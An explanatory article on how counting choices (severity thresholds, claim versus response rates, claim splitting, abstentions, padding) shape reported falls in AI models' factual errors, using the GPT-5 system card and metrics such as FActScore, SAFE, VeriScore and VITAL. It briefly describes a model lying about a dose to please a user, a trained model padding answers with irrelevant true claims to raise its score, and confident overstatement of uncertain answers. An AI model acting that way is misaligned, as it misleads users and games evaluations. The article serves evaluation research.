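# How the Definition of a Serious Factual Error Changes Reported Gains in AI Honesty

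## What a reported fall in factual errors is made of

When a developer releases a new language model, it often announces that the model makes a certain percentage fewer factual errors than an older one. That percentage depends on what the developer counted as an error and what it divided the count by. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which reports test results for the company's GPT-5 models, gives two figures for one model in one evaluation. The share of individual statements with an error of any size fell by 26%, while the share of whole responses with at least one major error fell by 44%.

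Developers and journalists tend to present a drop in errors as a sign that a model has become more honest. Whether it is depends on which errors went away and why.

### From prompts to a percentage

A figure of this kind comes at the end of a series of steps, most of which involve a choice.

1. The evaluator chooses prompts, the questions or instructions to put to the model. They may come from real users' conversations, from a public test set, or from fields such as medicine, law and finance, where a wrong answer could be costly (high-stakes prompts).
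2. The model answers each prompt, with or without access to the web, and the evaluator collects the responses.
3. A grader, which may be a person or another language model, splits each response into claims. A claim is one statement that a reader can check as true or false on its own.
4. The grader looks for evidence and judges each claim. A claim that the evidence shows to be false is a factual error, whatever the model knew or intended.
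5. The grader gives each error a severity, meaning how much it matters, usually judged by the harm or misunderstanding it could cause.
6. The evaluator decides how severity enters the count. A severity threshold is the grade an error must reach to count at all, such as "major". A severity weight is the number by which the evaluator multiplies an error of a given grade before adding the errors up.
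7. The evaluator totals the errors and divides by the number of claims or of responses.
8. The evaluator puts an older model through the same steps and reports the difference.

Some evaluations don't rate the severity of errors. For its tests on public question sets, OpenAI had an earlier model, o3, list the relevant claims in each response, check them on the web in batches of ten, and mark each one true, false or unsure. But in the evaluation behind the 26% and 44% figures, a grading model sorted errors into major and minor.

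### Four claims, two errors

Suppose a user asks a chatbot what paracetamol is and how much of it an adult can take in a day. The response (an invented one) reads:

Suppose a model writes, "Paracetamol is a painkiller. In the United States it is called acetaminophen. It went on sale there as Tylenol in 1956. A healthy adult can take up to 8 grams a day." The date is wrong by a year, since Tylenol went on sale in 1955, and the dose is dangerously wrong, at twice the usual maximum of 4 grams a day.

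Each sentence contains one claim. The first two are true. The third is off by a year, since Tylenol went on sale in 1955. The fourth is dangerous because the usual adult maximum is 4 grams a day, and twice that can cause serious liver damage.

The claim-level error rate is the share of all checked claims that are false, here two out of four, or 50%. The rate also depends on how unsure claims are counted. If the grader cannot settle the Tylenol date and marks it "unsure", one false claim remains, and the rate is 25% if the unsure claim stays in the denominator or 33% if it is dropped.

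The response-level error rate is the share of responses containing at least one error that the evaluator counts. For a single response, the rate is 100% if it contains any such error and 0% otherwise. If 30 out of 100 responses contain such an error, the rate is 30%, whether each of the 30 has one error or ten.

Neither rate yet separates the date from the dose. A grader can separate them with the severity scale in *ERRORQUAKE* (2026), a study of how severe the errors of freely downloadable models are. The scale runs from 0 to 4 in half-points. A date that is off by one in an irrelevant direction scores 0.5, a "trivial imprecision". The dose probably scores 2.5, a "substantial error", meaning a wrong claim that is central to the question and would clearly mislead a reader who acted on it. But a grader could also defend 3.0, a "major error", meaning a response built around a wrong central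 claim. If the evaluator counts only errors of 3.0 and above, the choice between those two grades decides whether an overdose appears in the results. From here on, the threshold is 2.0, which counts the dose but not the date. The date has a severity weight of 1 and the dose a weight of 5, the same ratio as their grades.

Two newer models might each repeat the response with one correction, the first to the date and the second to the dose. A fall in an error rate is commonly given either as an absolute reduction, which is the difference in percentage points, or as a relative reduction, which is that difference as a share of the old rate. A fall from 50% to 25% is an absolute reduction of 25 points and a relative reduction of 50%. A fall from 2% to 1% is also a relative reduction of 50%, though it prevents far fewer errors. Announcements mostly give the relative figure, as OpenAI did for both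 of its percentages, and this table does too.

| What the evaluator counts | Old model | Corrects only the date | Corrects only the dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim-level error rate | 50% | 25% (down 50%) | 25% (down 50%) |
| Response-level rate, any error | 100% | 100% (no change) | 100% (no change) |
| Response-level rate, errors graded 2.0 or above | 100% | 100% (no change) | 0% (down 100%) |
| Sum of severity weights | 6 | 5 (down 17%) | 1 (down 83%) |

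The two newer models have the same claim-level error rate, although one of them still recommends an overdose. Looking at a single response exaggerates the effect. The gaps narrow over thousands of responses, but they may not disappear.

Some researchers attach weights to all claims, true ones included, according to how important each claim is to the answer. *MAD-Fact* (2025), a method in which several language models debate whether the claims in a long answer are true, uses a score of this type:

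weighted precision = (sum of the weights of the true claims) ÷ (sum of the weights of all claims)

If "paracetamol is a painkiller" has a weight of 3, the American name 1, the date 1 and the dose 5, the true claims carry 4 of 10 points. Weighted precision is therefore 40%, compared with an unweighted share of 50%. Unlike in a sum of severity weights, true statements can dilute a serious error in this score. Adding one more true claim with a weight of 5 raises weighted precision to 60%, even though the dangerous dose is still in the text.

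### Omissions and abstentions

The third fault in the paracetamol response is that it does not warn that many cold and flu remedies also contain the drug, which means people can exceed the limit without noticing. A count of false claims misses omissions of needed information like this one, because there is no claim to judge. Omissions can even lower the count. Suppose another newer model leaves out the sentence about the dose. Its claim-level error rate falls from 50% to 33% and its serious errors fall to zero, even though it has not given the dose the user asked for.

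*All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) measured this weakness by comparing normal responses with responses that lacked key information and responses that got it wrong. FActScore, a widely used measure of the share of a response's claims that a reference source supports, was about the same for the normal and incomplete responses and only 5–7% lower for the wrong ones. A measure of how many of the needed facts appear did little better on open-ended questions, where all three kinds of response scored within 6% of one another. Checking whether a response contained any false vital claim was the best way to detect wrong key information. It identified 75% of the wrong responses to open-ended questions and almost 90% of those to questions with a single answer.

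Omissions therefore need a separate measure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 includes one for failures to mention facts "that the user would clearly find important". Anthropic scores these omissions in an audit of the model's general conduct and counts wrong answers to factual questions separately.

An abstention is a response in which the model says it does not know or declines to answer. Like an omission, it lowers an error rate without adding correct information, but the user can see it. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. As a share of all questions, errors fell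 by 65% in relative terms, while correct answers also fell slightly. As a share of attempted questions, errors fell from about 76% to about 54%, a relative reduction of less than 30%.

Which denominator is fairer depends on how much an abstention is worth to the user. Anthropic makes that judgement explicit on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual questions on which the model can't look anything up. It subtracts wrong answers from right ones and scores abstentions as zero. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. It would have looked worse on a count of errors alone, but the difference between the two models' net scores was within the margin of error.

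### Factual error, hallucination and dishonesty

In headlines, developers usually write "hallucination" rather than "factual error", though the word has no settled meaning. OpenAI defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models", which is close to factual error. But the GPT-5 system card uses "hallucination rate" for the share of claims with a minor or major error in one test, and for the share of questions with a wrong answer in another. *HAD* (2025), which presents models for detecting hallucinations, extends the term to credible-looking output that is unfaithful to a text the user supplied. Under that definition, if a user asks for a summary of a leaflet that gives the maximum dose as 3 grams, a summary that says 4 grams contains a hallucination, even though 4 grams is the usual maximum.

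Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, use "hallucination" more narrowly, for confident errors only. A wrong answer such as "it may be 8 grams, but I am not sure" would not qualify. They audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four reported having done so in their own work.

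The word also covers errors that behave differently. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, describe two models that gave the same wrong answer to an exam question about treating a pregnant patient. When the researchers shuffled the answer options, one model's choice changed from one version to the next, while the other kept choosing tetracycline, a drug with known risks in pregnancy. An ordinary benchmark records one error for each, although the first model would confuse its users and the second would repeatedly misinform them. The terms for these kinds of error also vary. Ganesh and colleagues note that some writers call the random kind "confabulation", while Kim and colleagues use that name for errors that no rewording of the question corrects.

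Honesty here means agreement between what a model asserts and what it internally represents as true, including how sure it is. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement that differs from the model's belief, made with the intent that the receiver take it as true, and an inaccuracy as a belief that is itself false. A "belief" in this sense is only the answer that a model gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it towards another. If the chatbot consistently answers "8 grams" to neutral questions, the overdose in its response is an honest mistake. If it consistently answers "4 grams" to neutral questions but writes "8 grams" to please a user who wants a higher limit, the overdose is a lie. The evaluator counts one serious factual error in both cases. Another model might answer "8 grams" to neutral questions but "4 grams" under pressure,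 and its dishonest answer would pass the fact-check.

A correct answer can also be overconfident. In its July 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure about. Some of these answers may well be correct, and a count of false claims would miss those even though they misstate how sure the model was.

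Developers and journalists still present error counts as evidence of honesty. Anthropic reports its factual-question scores under the heading "Honesty and hallucinations", next to a test of whether the model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Gizmodo's *The End of Bullshit AI* said GPT-5 was less likely to "hallucinate" or "lie with confidence", as if these were the same thing. Ren and colleagues complain that developers often mistake tests of truthfulness for tests of honesty, so a model with more knowledge appears more honest.

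Researchers use error rates to measure honesty partly because a grader can check a claim against the world without access to what the model represents as true. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) acknowledges that honesty is "operationally undefined" where researchers lack insight into what a model assesses to be true. Even without that insight, they can still measure the model's error rate.

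OpenAI makes a better argument that a fall in errors can be a sign of greater honesty about uncertainty. Most tests award a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that guesses outscores one that admits uncertainty. A model that guesses confidently presents something it does not know as knowledge, and it will make fewer errors if it stops guessing. The SimpleQA result fits this argument fairly well. The newer model gave slightly fewer correct answers, so the fall in its errors can be explained by its more frequent abstentions but not by greater knowledge. The inference is much weaker where correct answers rise as errors fall, because a model that had merely learned more facts would produce the same pattern.

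## Splitting a response into claims

In the paracetamol example each sentence held one claim, but sentences in real answers often hold several. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found an average of 4.4 pieces of information per sentence in biographies written by ChatGPT, and about 40% of the sentences mixed statements that Wikipedia supports with statements it does not. Marking a mixed sentence true or false misjudges part of it, so evaluators split sentences into smaller claims. How finely they split the sentences and which claims they keep determine the denominator of the claim-level error rate.

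### FActScore

Most later work copies the way Min and colleagues split a response into claims. They call each claim an atomic fact, a short statement that carries one piece of information. "Marie Curie was a Polish-born physicist who won two Nobel Prizes" contains three atomic facts, which cover her birthplace, her profession and her prizes.

1. They chose 183 people with Wikipedia pages, from the famous to the obscure, and asked each model for a biography.
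2. They set aside the responses in which the model declined to answer.
3. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, split each remaining response into atomic facts, and human annotators corrected the list.
4. Other annotators marked each fact as irrelevant to the request, or else looked for it in English Wikipedia and marked it supported or not supported.

The score for one response is a plain proportion, and a model's score is the average over the responses it did not decline to give:

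FActScore = (atomic facts that the source supports) ÷ (all atomic facts in the response)

ChatGPT scored 58%, InstructGPT 42%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71%. Because hand-checking cost about $4 per response, Min and colleagues also built an automated version, in which a language model checks each fact against passages from Wikipedia. The best variant for each model came within two points of the score from hand-checking. The automated version has no "irrelevant" label, whereas in hand-checking, facts labeled irrelevant counted against the model because they stayed in the denominator.

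The formula rests on three stated assumptions: nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, the source does not contradict itself, and every fact is equally important. The third assumption causes few problems in a biography, where it is hard to say whether a birthplace matters more than a job. In the paracetamol response, it gives a claim about a launch date the same weight as a claim about an overdose.

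Min and colleagues acknowledge that the score leaves some things out. Their example is a biography of Mary I of England that has sound facts but doesn't explain how she returned to the line of succession. They recommend reporting the score with the abstention rate and the average number of facts per response. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, restates all three assumptions.

### SAFE, LongFact and a target number of facts

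A model can raise a score like this by writing less. In 2024 Jerry Wei and colleagues tried to prevent this with LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts on 38 topics, and SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator. SAFE uses a language model to split the response into claims, rewrite vague references such as "he" or "the film" so that each claim stands alone, drop irrelevant claims, and check the rest against Google results.

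The accompanying score, F1@K, adds a target number of facts, K. If S is the number of supported claims and T is the number of all claims checked, then:

precision P = S ÷ T

recall R = S ÷ K, or 1 if S is larger than K

F1@K = 2PR ÷ (P + R), or 0 if S is 0

This is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either is low. With K = 64, a response with 20 claims, 18 of them supported, has a precision of 0.90, a recall of 0.28 and an F1@K of 0.43. A response with 80 claims, 64 of them supported, has a precision of 0.80, a recall of 1 and an F1@K of 0.89. The longer response scores about twice as high, although it contains 16 unsupported claims and the shorter one contains only two.

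The choice of K can change the score a lot. *HalluLens* (2025), a hallucination benchmark, lists GPT-4 Turbo's F1@K as 95.0 when K is 64 and 66.4 when K is 178. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision in that comparison, 92.8, but an F1@64 of only 73.5 because it wrote less. The test prompts also encourage long answers. *FactAlign* (2024), which trained models to be more factual and scored them with SAFE's procedure, followed SAFE in adding a line to every prompt that asks for as many details and examples as possible. Few users ask for that, so a good F1@K is weak evidence of a low error rate in ordinary answers. OpenAI later used LongFact and FActScore prompts in its GPT-5 evaluation, with its own grader.

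### VeriScore and the difference between unsupported and false

Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, objected that FActScore and SAFE treat all text as checkable claims. SAFE produced the claim "3.2 is a number", for example. It also extracted four claims about Longwood House from one passage: that it is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best Napoleonic museums, and one of the best in the world.

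VeriScore keeps only verifiable claims and leaves out advice, opinion and fiction. Each claim must describe a single event or state, with any details of time and place needed to identify it. The language model that extracts the claims reads each sentence together with its neighbours, so it can replace pronouns with the names they refer to without SAFE's separate rewriting step. Three annotators compared claim lists from the two methods and preferred VeriScore's in 93% of their judgements.

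The checking step matters at least as much when the result is read as an error rate. Song and colleagues had annotators check 320 claims by hand against search results. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 2.8%, and were inconclusive for the other 42%, often because the claim was too vague or no page mentioned part of it. VeriScore merges the contradicted and inconclusive claims into one "unsupported" category. The error rate in that sample is about 3% if only contradicted claims count as factual errors, and 45% if inconclusive claims count too.

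Many of the unconfirmed claims are probably true. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (October 2026), Amatya, Setty and colleagues tried to reproduce five published training methods. They labelled 300 claims by hand and compared the labels with VeriScore's. Where the two human labellers agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. An error rate based on its rejections would therefore be too high.

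VeriScore is still in use. *VeriFastScore* (2025) offers a faster version, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore, run with GPT-5, as its main measure. The most criticized part of VeriScore is K, which is set to the median number of claims per response across the models being compared. When Amatya and colleagues rescored one set of biographies, raising K from 5 to 29 lowered the untrained model's score from 0.44 to 0.33. Adding one more model to the comparison raised K from 20 to 23, and the only statistically significant gain they had found in full-length answers disappeared.

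In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) replace the target number with a list of facts. They retrieve documents on the question, extract the facts in them, and have a language model rate each fact's relevance to the question and its salience (how central it is to the topic), each from 1 to 5. Recall is the share of listed facts that the response covers, with or without weights. The models they tested covered the few most important facts better than the full list. They also conclude that models do much better on precision than on recall, but this depends on the prompts, since three of their six models had higher recall than precision on LongFact.

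*Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) goes further and replaces the flat list of yes-or-no checks with a structured rubric. It argues that a flat list cannot express the order or grouping of facts, even with importance weights.

### How the split changes the rate

Suppose a response has five sentences and one is false. The table shows how the claim-level error rate changes depending on how the grader splits the response.

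| How the grader splits the five sentences | False claims | All claims | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One claim per sentence | 1 | 5 | 20% |
| Each true sentence in two, the false one whole | 1 | 9 | 11% |
| Every sentence in two, with one half of the false sentence true | 1 | 10 | 10% |
| Every sentence in two, with both halves of the false sentence false | 2 | 10 | 20% |
| Only the false sentence in two, with both halves false | 2 | 6 | 33% |

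A false sentence often has a true part. "Tylenol went on sale in the United States in 1956" yields one true claim about the country and one false claim about the year. The rate in the second row is 44% lower in relative terms than the rate in the first, even though the response is the same.

Splitting a response more finely lowers the error rate when the extra claims come mainly from true material, and raises it when they come mainly from false material. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) tested which happens in practice. It split biographies of 500 people by each of 12 models in several ways and scored every version with FActScore. Depending on the method, the average biography yielded between 20 and 44 claims, and the average score ranged from 24% to 35%.

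The 24% came from a method based on a grammar parser, which often produced claims that were not in the original sentence. The methods that prompted a language model scored within a range of only 33% to 35%. The finest of these produced 43.5 claims per biography and scored 33.0%, while FActScore's own splitter produced 32.6 claims and scored 35.3%. Here the finer split made the models look slightly worse, the opposite of the 20%-to-11% case. The coarsest splitter, with 20.2 claims, also scored 33.0%.

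A developer comparing two models would use the same splitter for both, which removes part of the problem, but the choice of splitter still affects the result. In the published scores, GPT-4's share of unsupported claims is about 8% lower than ChatGPT's in relative terms with FActScore's own splitter and about 6% lower with the finest one. With the parser, it is 2% higher, which reverses the ranking. Switching between reasonable splitters probably won't reverse a large gain, but it can shift a small one.

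Wanner and colleagues recommend checking each claim against the sentence it came from and discarding any that the sentence does not support. Doing this raised the average score with FActScore's splitter from 35.3% to 38.0%, which suggests that the splitter introduced some of the errors attributed to the models.

When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same responses, it extracted identical claims from fewer than half of them. The choice of evidence had a larger effect. When they checked biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web results, precision fell by about 20 points and the ranking of the models changed. They compared five training methods, and none of those that still produced long answers changed the scores by as much.

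Still, scores based on counting claims do fall as an answer gets worse. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, in *Peut-on faire confiance aux juges ?* (2025), took 100 questions with known answers and produced five versions of each answer, one a faithful paraphrase and four with progressively more errors. A metric that split the answers into claims and compared them with the known answer tracked the decline more closely than language models asked to judge each answer as a whole. But because they deliberately mixed important and minor facts at every step, their test cannot show whether an important error lowers the score more than a minor one.

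### Padding with true statements

Adding true statements to a response also lowers its error rate in an unweighted count. If the paracetamol response added that paracetamol is a medicine, that medicines can have side effects, that a gram is a unit of mass and that Tylenol is a brand, its error rate would drop from 50% to 25%.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed in *CORE* that a biography of Joe Biden can earn a perfect precision score by repeating "Biden is a human" ten times. They also found that models trained to write obvious or repetitive text easily scored above 80% without conveying any substantial knowledge.

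Training can lead a model to pad its responses with true but irrelevant claims, even if nobody intends it. Amatya and colleagues trained one model with a reward that rose with the number of supported claims. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model replied that it had no information about him, then explained that garden designers plan gardens and consider the climate and the soil. The response scored 0.93 out of 1 for factuality and zero for relevance. For every training method that still produced long responses, about two fifths of those responses contained true but irrelevant claims.

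Researchers have proposed two kinds of repair:

- **Removing repetition and triviality.** CORE, the filter that Jiang and colleagues designed, sits between the splitting and the checking. It never keeps two claims if one follows from the other, and it weights each remaining claim by how surprising it is, given statements that would be true of almost anyone, such as "this person exists". "Biden is a human" then earns nothing, however often it appears. But surprise is a poor guide to importance. A launch date is probably about as surprising as a dose, so the filter would keep both.
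- **Removing irrelevant claims.** Amatya and colleagues had a language model strike out supported claims that did not address the prompt. Precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on a broader set of factual requests. The filter was overzealous, however. Against their hand labels, it was right about only 55% of the claims it removed, so the true effect of padding is smaller than those figures. Song and colleagues had made a similar complaint about SAFE's relevance check, which also threw out claims worth checking.

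Both repairs tidy up the denominator, and every claim that survives relevance filtering still counts the same.

### VITAL: labelling claims by their importance to the question

Evaluators sorted facts by importance before language-model chatbots existed. In 2003 Ellen Voorhees described the evaluation of question-answering systems at TREC, a long-running series of tests for search technology. For each question, assessors listed "nuggets", which were small pieces of correct and useful information. They marked a nugget "vital" if a good answer needed it and "okay" if it was good to have but not necessary. In 2006 Jimmy Lin and Dina Demner-Fushman replaced the two labels with finer grades by combining the votes of several assessors. More recent software uses a language model to write and label the nuggets.

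Nuggets come from documents about the question, while claims come from the response itself. An evaluator lists the nuggets before looking at any response, and so can tell when a response leaves one out.

*All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* introduces VITAL, a set of measures that accounts for the importance of each claim. After the usual splitting, GPT-4o receives the question and the list of claims. It ranks the claims by importance to the question and labels each one vital, okay or less important. GPT-4o is instructed to ignore whether a claim is true, so that a wrong answer to the question still ranks at the top. A later step checks the facts.

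The measures then count only vital items. VITAL precision is the share of vital claims that the source supports, and VITAL recall is the share of vital nuggets that the response contains. Two further measures score each response as a whole, one by whether any vital claim is unsupported and the other by whether any vital nugget is missing.

The researchers built VITALERRORS to test these measures, using 6,733 questions from six existing collections. 3,000 have a single answer, such as trivia questions, and 3,733 are open-ended, such as requests for a biography. GPT-4o wrote a paragraph in reply to each question, then made two altered copies. It removed the most important piece of information from one and made that information false in the other, changing as little else as possible. For example, when the question was which tribe Geronimo belonged to, the original answer was Apache. The "missing"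 copy lacks the opening sentence, and the "wrong" copy gives Sioux as the answer. The alterations are not always clean, since this wrong copy still mentions the Chiricahua Apache later on.

The table gives the results in percent. Higher is better for the first four measures, and lower is better for the last two.

| Measure | Questions | Original | Key fact missing | Key fact wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
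| FActScore | Single-answer | 82.6 | 82.8 | 76.6 |
| | Open-ended | 83.6 | 83.6 | 78.8 |
| VITAL precision | Single-answer | 72.8 | 72.2 | 48.7 |
| | Open-ended | 82.7 | 82.9 | 75.4 |
| Recall of all nuggets | Single-answer | 27.7 | 19.1 | 23.5 |
| | Open-ended | 24.4 | 18.6 | 23.2 |
| VITAL recall | Single-answer | 52.4 | 27.5 | 36.7 |
| | Open-ended | 40.9 | 29.9 | 37.9 |
| Responses with any vital claim unsupported | Single-answer | 45.0 | 42.2 | 89.5 |
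| | Open-ended | 52.7 | 45.5 | 73.8 |
| Responses with any vital nugget missing | Single-answer | 54.3 | 68.1 | 68.5 |
| | Open-ended | 87.2 | 91.2 | 88.6 |

When the key fact in a single-answer response is false, VITAL precision falls by 24 points, about four times as much as FActScore. Most of that difference arises because VITAL precision is calculated over fewer claims. The average single-answer response has about 22 claims, of which only four or five are vital, so one false claim lowers precision by about 4.5 points if all claims are counted and by more than 20 if only vital ones are. VITAL precision has a smaller advantage on open-ended questions, where it falls by 7 points and FActScore by 5. The model labels more than 11 claims per response as vital on these questions, which is understandable because it is unclear which facts a biography must contain.

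The response-level check catches most of the falsified answers, but it also flags 45% of the original single-answer responses and 53% of the original open-ended ones. Some of those flags may be correct, because GPT-4o wrote the originals and may have made errors. Others may come from sources that don't mention a true claim. A flag on an individual response is therefore weak evidence that its key fact was falsified. The difference in flag rates between falsified and original responses, 45 points on single-answer questions and 21 on open-ended ones, is a better guide to what the measure adds.

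Deleting the key fact makes a response slightly less likely to fail this check, since fewer vital claims remain that could be wrong. One altered answer, to a question about who wrote a Whitney Houston song, has no vital claims left. A developer who reported only this measure would reward a model for leaving out the answer. VITAL recall penalizes this omission, falling from 52% to 27% on single-answer questions, but it needs a list of nuggets for every prompt.

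### Importance to the question and harm if wrong

VITAL's labels describe how much a claim matters to the question, which is different from severity because a central claim can contain a minor error and a peripheral claim can contain a serious one.

The falsified answer about the Whitney Houston song "I Wanna Dance with Somebody" names Diane Warren and David Foster as the writers instead of George Merrill and Shannon Rubicam. GPT-4o correctly labels the false claims vital under its instructions, though believing them would probably do little harm. A more dangerous error could be labeled background. If a user asks only what Americans call paracetamol, the response might say "acetaminophen" and add that an adult can take 8 grams a day. Under the same instructions, the name is vital and the dose is background, so VITAL precision would be 100% even though the dose is an overdose.

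Importance has some merit as a stand-in for harm. People are more likely to act on the answer to the question they asked than on a passing remark, so someone who asks for a dose is the person most likely to take it. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* similarly argues that key information gets the most attention and that errors in it do more harm. But the study offers no data from readers to support this, and it warns against relying on its measures in medicine without further safeguards. VITALERRORS can't show whether errors in important claims do more harm either, because nobody graded its errors for harm.

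Labelling the kind of mistake does not show how serious it is. In *InFi-Check*, Bai, Si and colleagues (2026) trained a checker to classify errors by type, such as a wrong entity, a wrong relation between entities, or a wrong circumstance such as time or place. These labels help someone correct the text, but 1956 for 1955 and 8 grams for 4 grams are the same kind of mistake, a wrong number in an otherwise correct sentence.

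A claim's importance to the answer is likely to work best as a proxy for harm on high-stakes prompts, where users often ask about the very thing that could hurt them. Across ordinary conversations, it would overcount harmless errors about trivia and miss dangerous errors made in passing. For example, a wrong dose is central to an answer about doses but incidental to an answer about drug names. To catch both errors, a grader has to judge each false claim separately for its place in the answer and for what would happen if the user believed it.

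## Counting by claim or by response in the GPT-5 evaluation

OpenAI's response-level result for GPT-5, which counts only major errors, shows a larger improvement than its claim-level result. GPT-5 may have cut serious errors more than trivial ones, but the comparison doesn't establish this, because the results also differ in whether they count responses or claims. OpenAI did not publish the figures that would settle the question.

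### The evaluation and its results

In August 2025, OpenAI compared two new models with the ones they replaced. A fast model for most questions, gpt-5-main, replaced GPT-4o, and a model that reasons before it answers, gpt-5-thinking, replaced o3. OpenAI gave all four models prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and let them browse the web. A grading model, also with web access, extracted the factual claims from each response and identified major and minor errors.

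| What OpenAI measured | GPT-4o | gpt-5-main | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims with an error of any size | 12.9% | 9.6% (down 26%) | 12.7% | 4.5% (down 65%) |
| Responses with at least one major error | 20.6% | 11.6% (down 44%) | 22.0% | 4.8% (down 78%) |
| Correct claims per response | 6.8 | 5.9 (down 13%) | 7.7 | 7.2 (down 6%) |

In absolute terms, nine fewer of every hundred gpt-5-main responses contained a major error, and 17 fewer of every hundred gpt-5-thinking responses did.

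OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), rounded the response-level reductions to about 45% and 80% and left out the word "major". It said GPT-5's responses were less likely "to contain a factual error", which most readers would take to mean an error of any size. *GPT-5 Is Here*, published in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, mixed up the two rows when it gave GPT-5's hallucination rate as "26% smaller than GPT-4o (11.6% vs 20.6%)". The 26% comes from the first row, but the rates in brackets come from the second, where the reduction is 44%.

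### How far to trust the grader

To check the grader, OpenAI had people independently judge claims the grader had extracted, and they agreed with it 75% of the time on whether a claim was factual. OpenAI reports no such check on how the grader separated major errors from minor ones. Two graders could agree on every false claim and still disagree about which were major, so the 75% figure does not validate the severity judgements behind the 44% and 78% reductions.

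Even for judging whether claims are true or false, 75% agreement is not obviously good. If 10% of the claims in a sample are false, a grader that marks every claim true will agree with a perfectly accurate person 90% of the time. OpenAI may have checked a sample with a much higher share of false claims, which would make 75% more impressive, but it does not describe the sample.

Other automated graders have done both better and worse. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared three of them with the majority verdict of three people on 786 claims from biographies. FActScore agreed with the majority 70% of the time, SAFE 84%, and the researchers' own method 89%. Claims from ordinary ChatGPT conversations are more varied and probably harder to check, so somewhat lower agreement would not be surprising.

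OpenAI reviewed the disagreements by hand and concluded that its grader "tends to correctly identify more factual errors than humans". Human annotators also missed errors in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025), where they compared pairs of long answers, one of which had factual errors inserted. Excluding ties, they picked the correct answer only 77% of the time. The best AI graders with web search did better. Choosing between two answers is a different task from checking a single claim, but the result makes OpenAI's explanation believable.

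*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) gives more mixed evidence. Two models checked news summaries against the original articles, and two people reviewed the cases where the models and the existing human labels did not all agree. When both models disagreed with the human label, the reviewers sided with the models in 71% of cases in one dataset and 87% in the other. When only Gemini 2.5 Flash disagreed, they sided with it about 75% of the time. For GPT-5 Mini, that figure was only 8% in one dataset and 30% in the other. The reviewers could read the models' reasons, which may have swayed them. How often a model is right when it disagrees with a human label seems to depend a lot on the model.

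OpenAI's explanation also doesn't fit well with its own error rates. The grader marked between 4.5% and 12.9% of claims false, depending on the model. If the human check used a representative sample of these claims, the grader would have marked at most about 13% of them false. Errors that the grader caught and people missed could then account for no more than 13 of the 25 percentage points of disagreement. The other 12 or more would be claims that people marked false and the grader accepted. The explanation works better if OpenAI deliberately included more false claims in the check, which would have been sensible.

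An imperfect grader does not necessarily exaggerate an improvement. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a standard formula for how a grader's mistakes distort a score. Rewritten for error rates, it is:

measured error rate = (true error rate × share of false claims the grader catches) + ((1 − true error rate) × share of true claims it wrongly flags)

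Suppose a new model halves the true error rate from 10% to 5%, and the grader catches 80% of false claims and wrongly flags 3% of true ones. The measured rate falls from 10.7% to about 6.9%, a relative reduction of only 36%, because the number of false alarms barely changes.

The comparison is less reliable if the grader works better on one model than on the other. If the grader never flags a true claim but catches 80% of the old model's false claims and only 60% of the new model's, a true fall from 10% to 5% would be measured as a fall from 8% to 3%, or a 63% reduction instead of 50%. This could happen if a better model makes errors that are harder to spot.

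Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that graders' accuracy differed widely between two models' answers to biology questions. On a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, one grader scored 0.09 on the first model's answers and 0.38 on the second's. Fiedler also shows that correcting both models' scores with the same estimate of the grader's accuracy can produce a confident result that favors the worse model. OpenAI does not break down its grader's agreement figure by model, so readers cannot tell whether the grader was equally accurate on the old and new models.

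### From false claims to responses with an error

OpenAI published the number of correct claims per response, which makes it possible to estimate how many errors a user would meet in one answer. The estimate assumes that the grader marked every claim either correct or false and that OpenAI pooled the claims, dividing all the false ones by all the claims from all responses. If *p* is the claim-level error rate, then:

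claims per response = correct claims per response ÷ (1 − *p*)

errors per response = *p* × claims per response

GPT-4o makes an average of about 7.8 claims per response (6.8 correct claims ÷ 0.871), of which about 1.0 is false. gpt-5-main makes about 6.5 (5.9 ÷ 0.904), of which about 0.63 are false. Errors per response therefore fall by 38%, while the share of claims that are false falls by 26%. Errors per response fall further because gpt-5-main also makes fewer claims.

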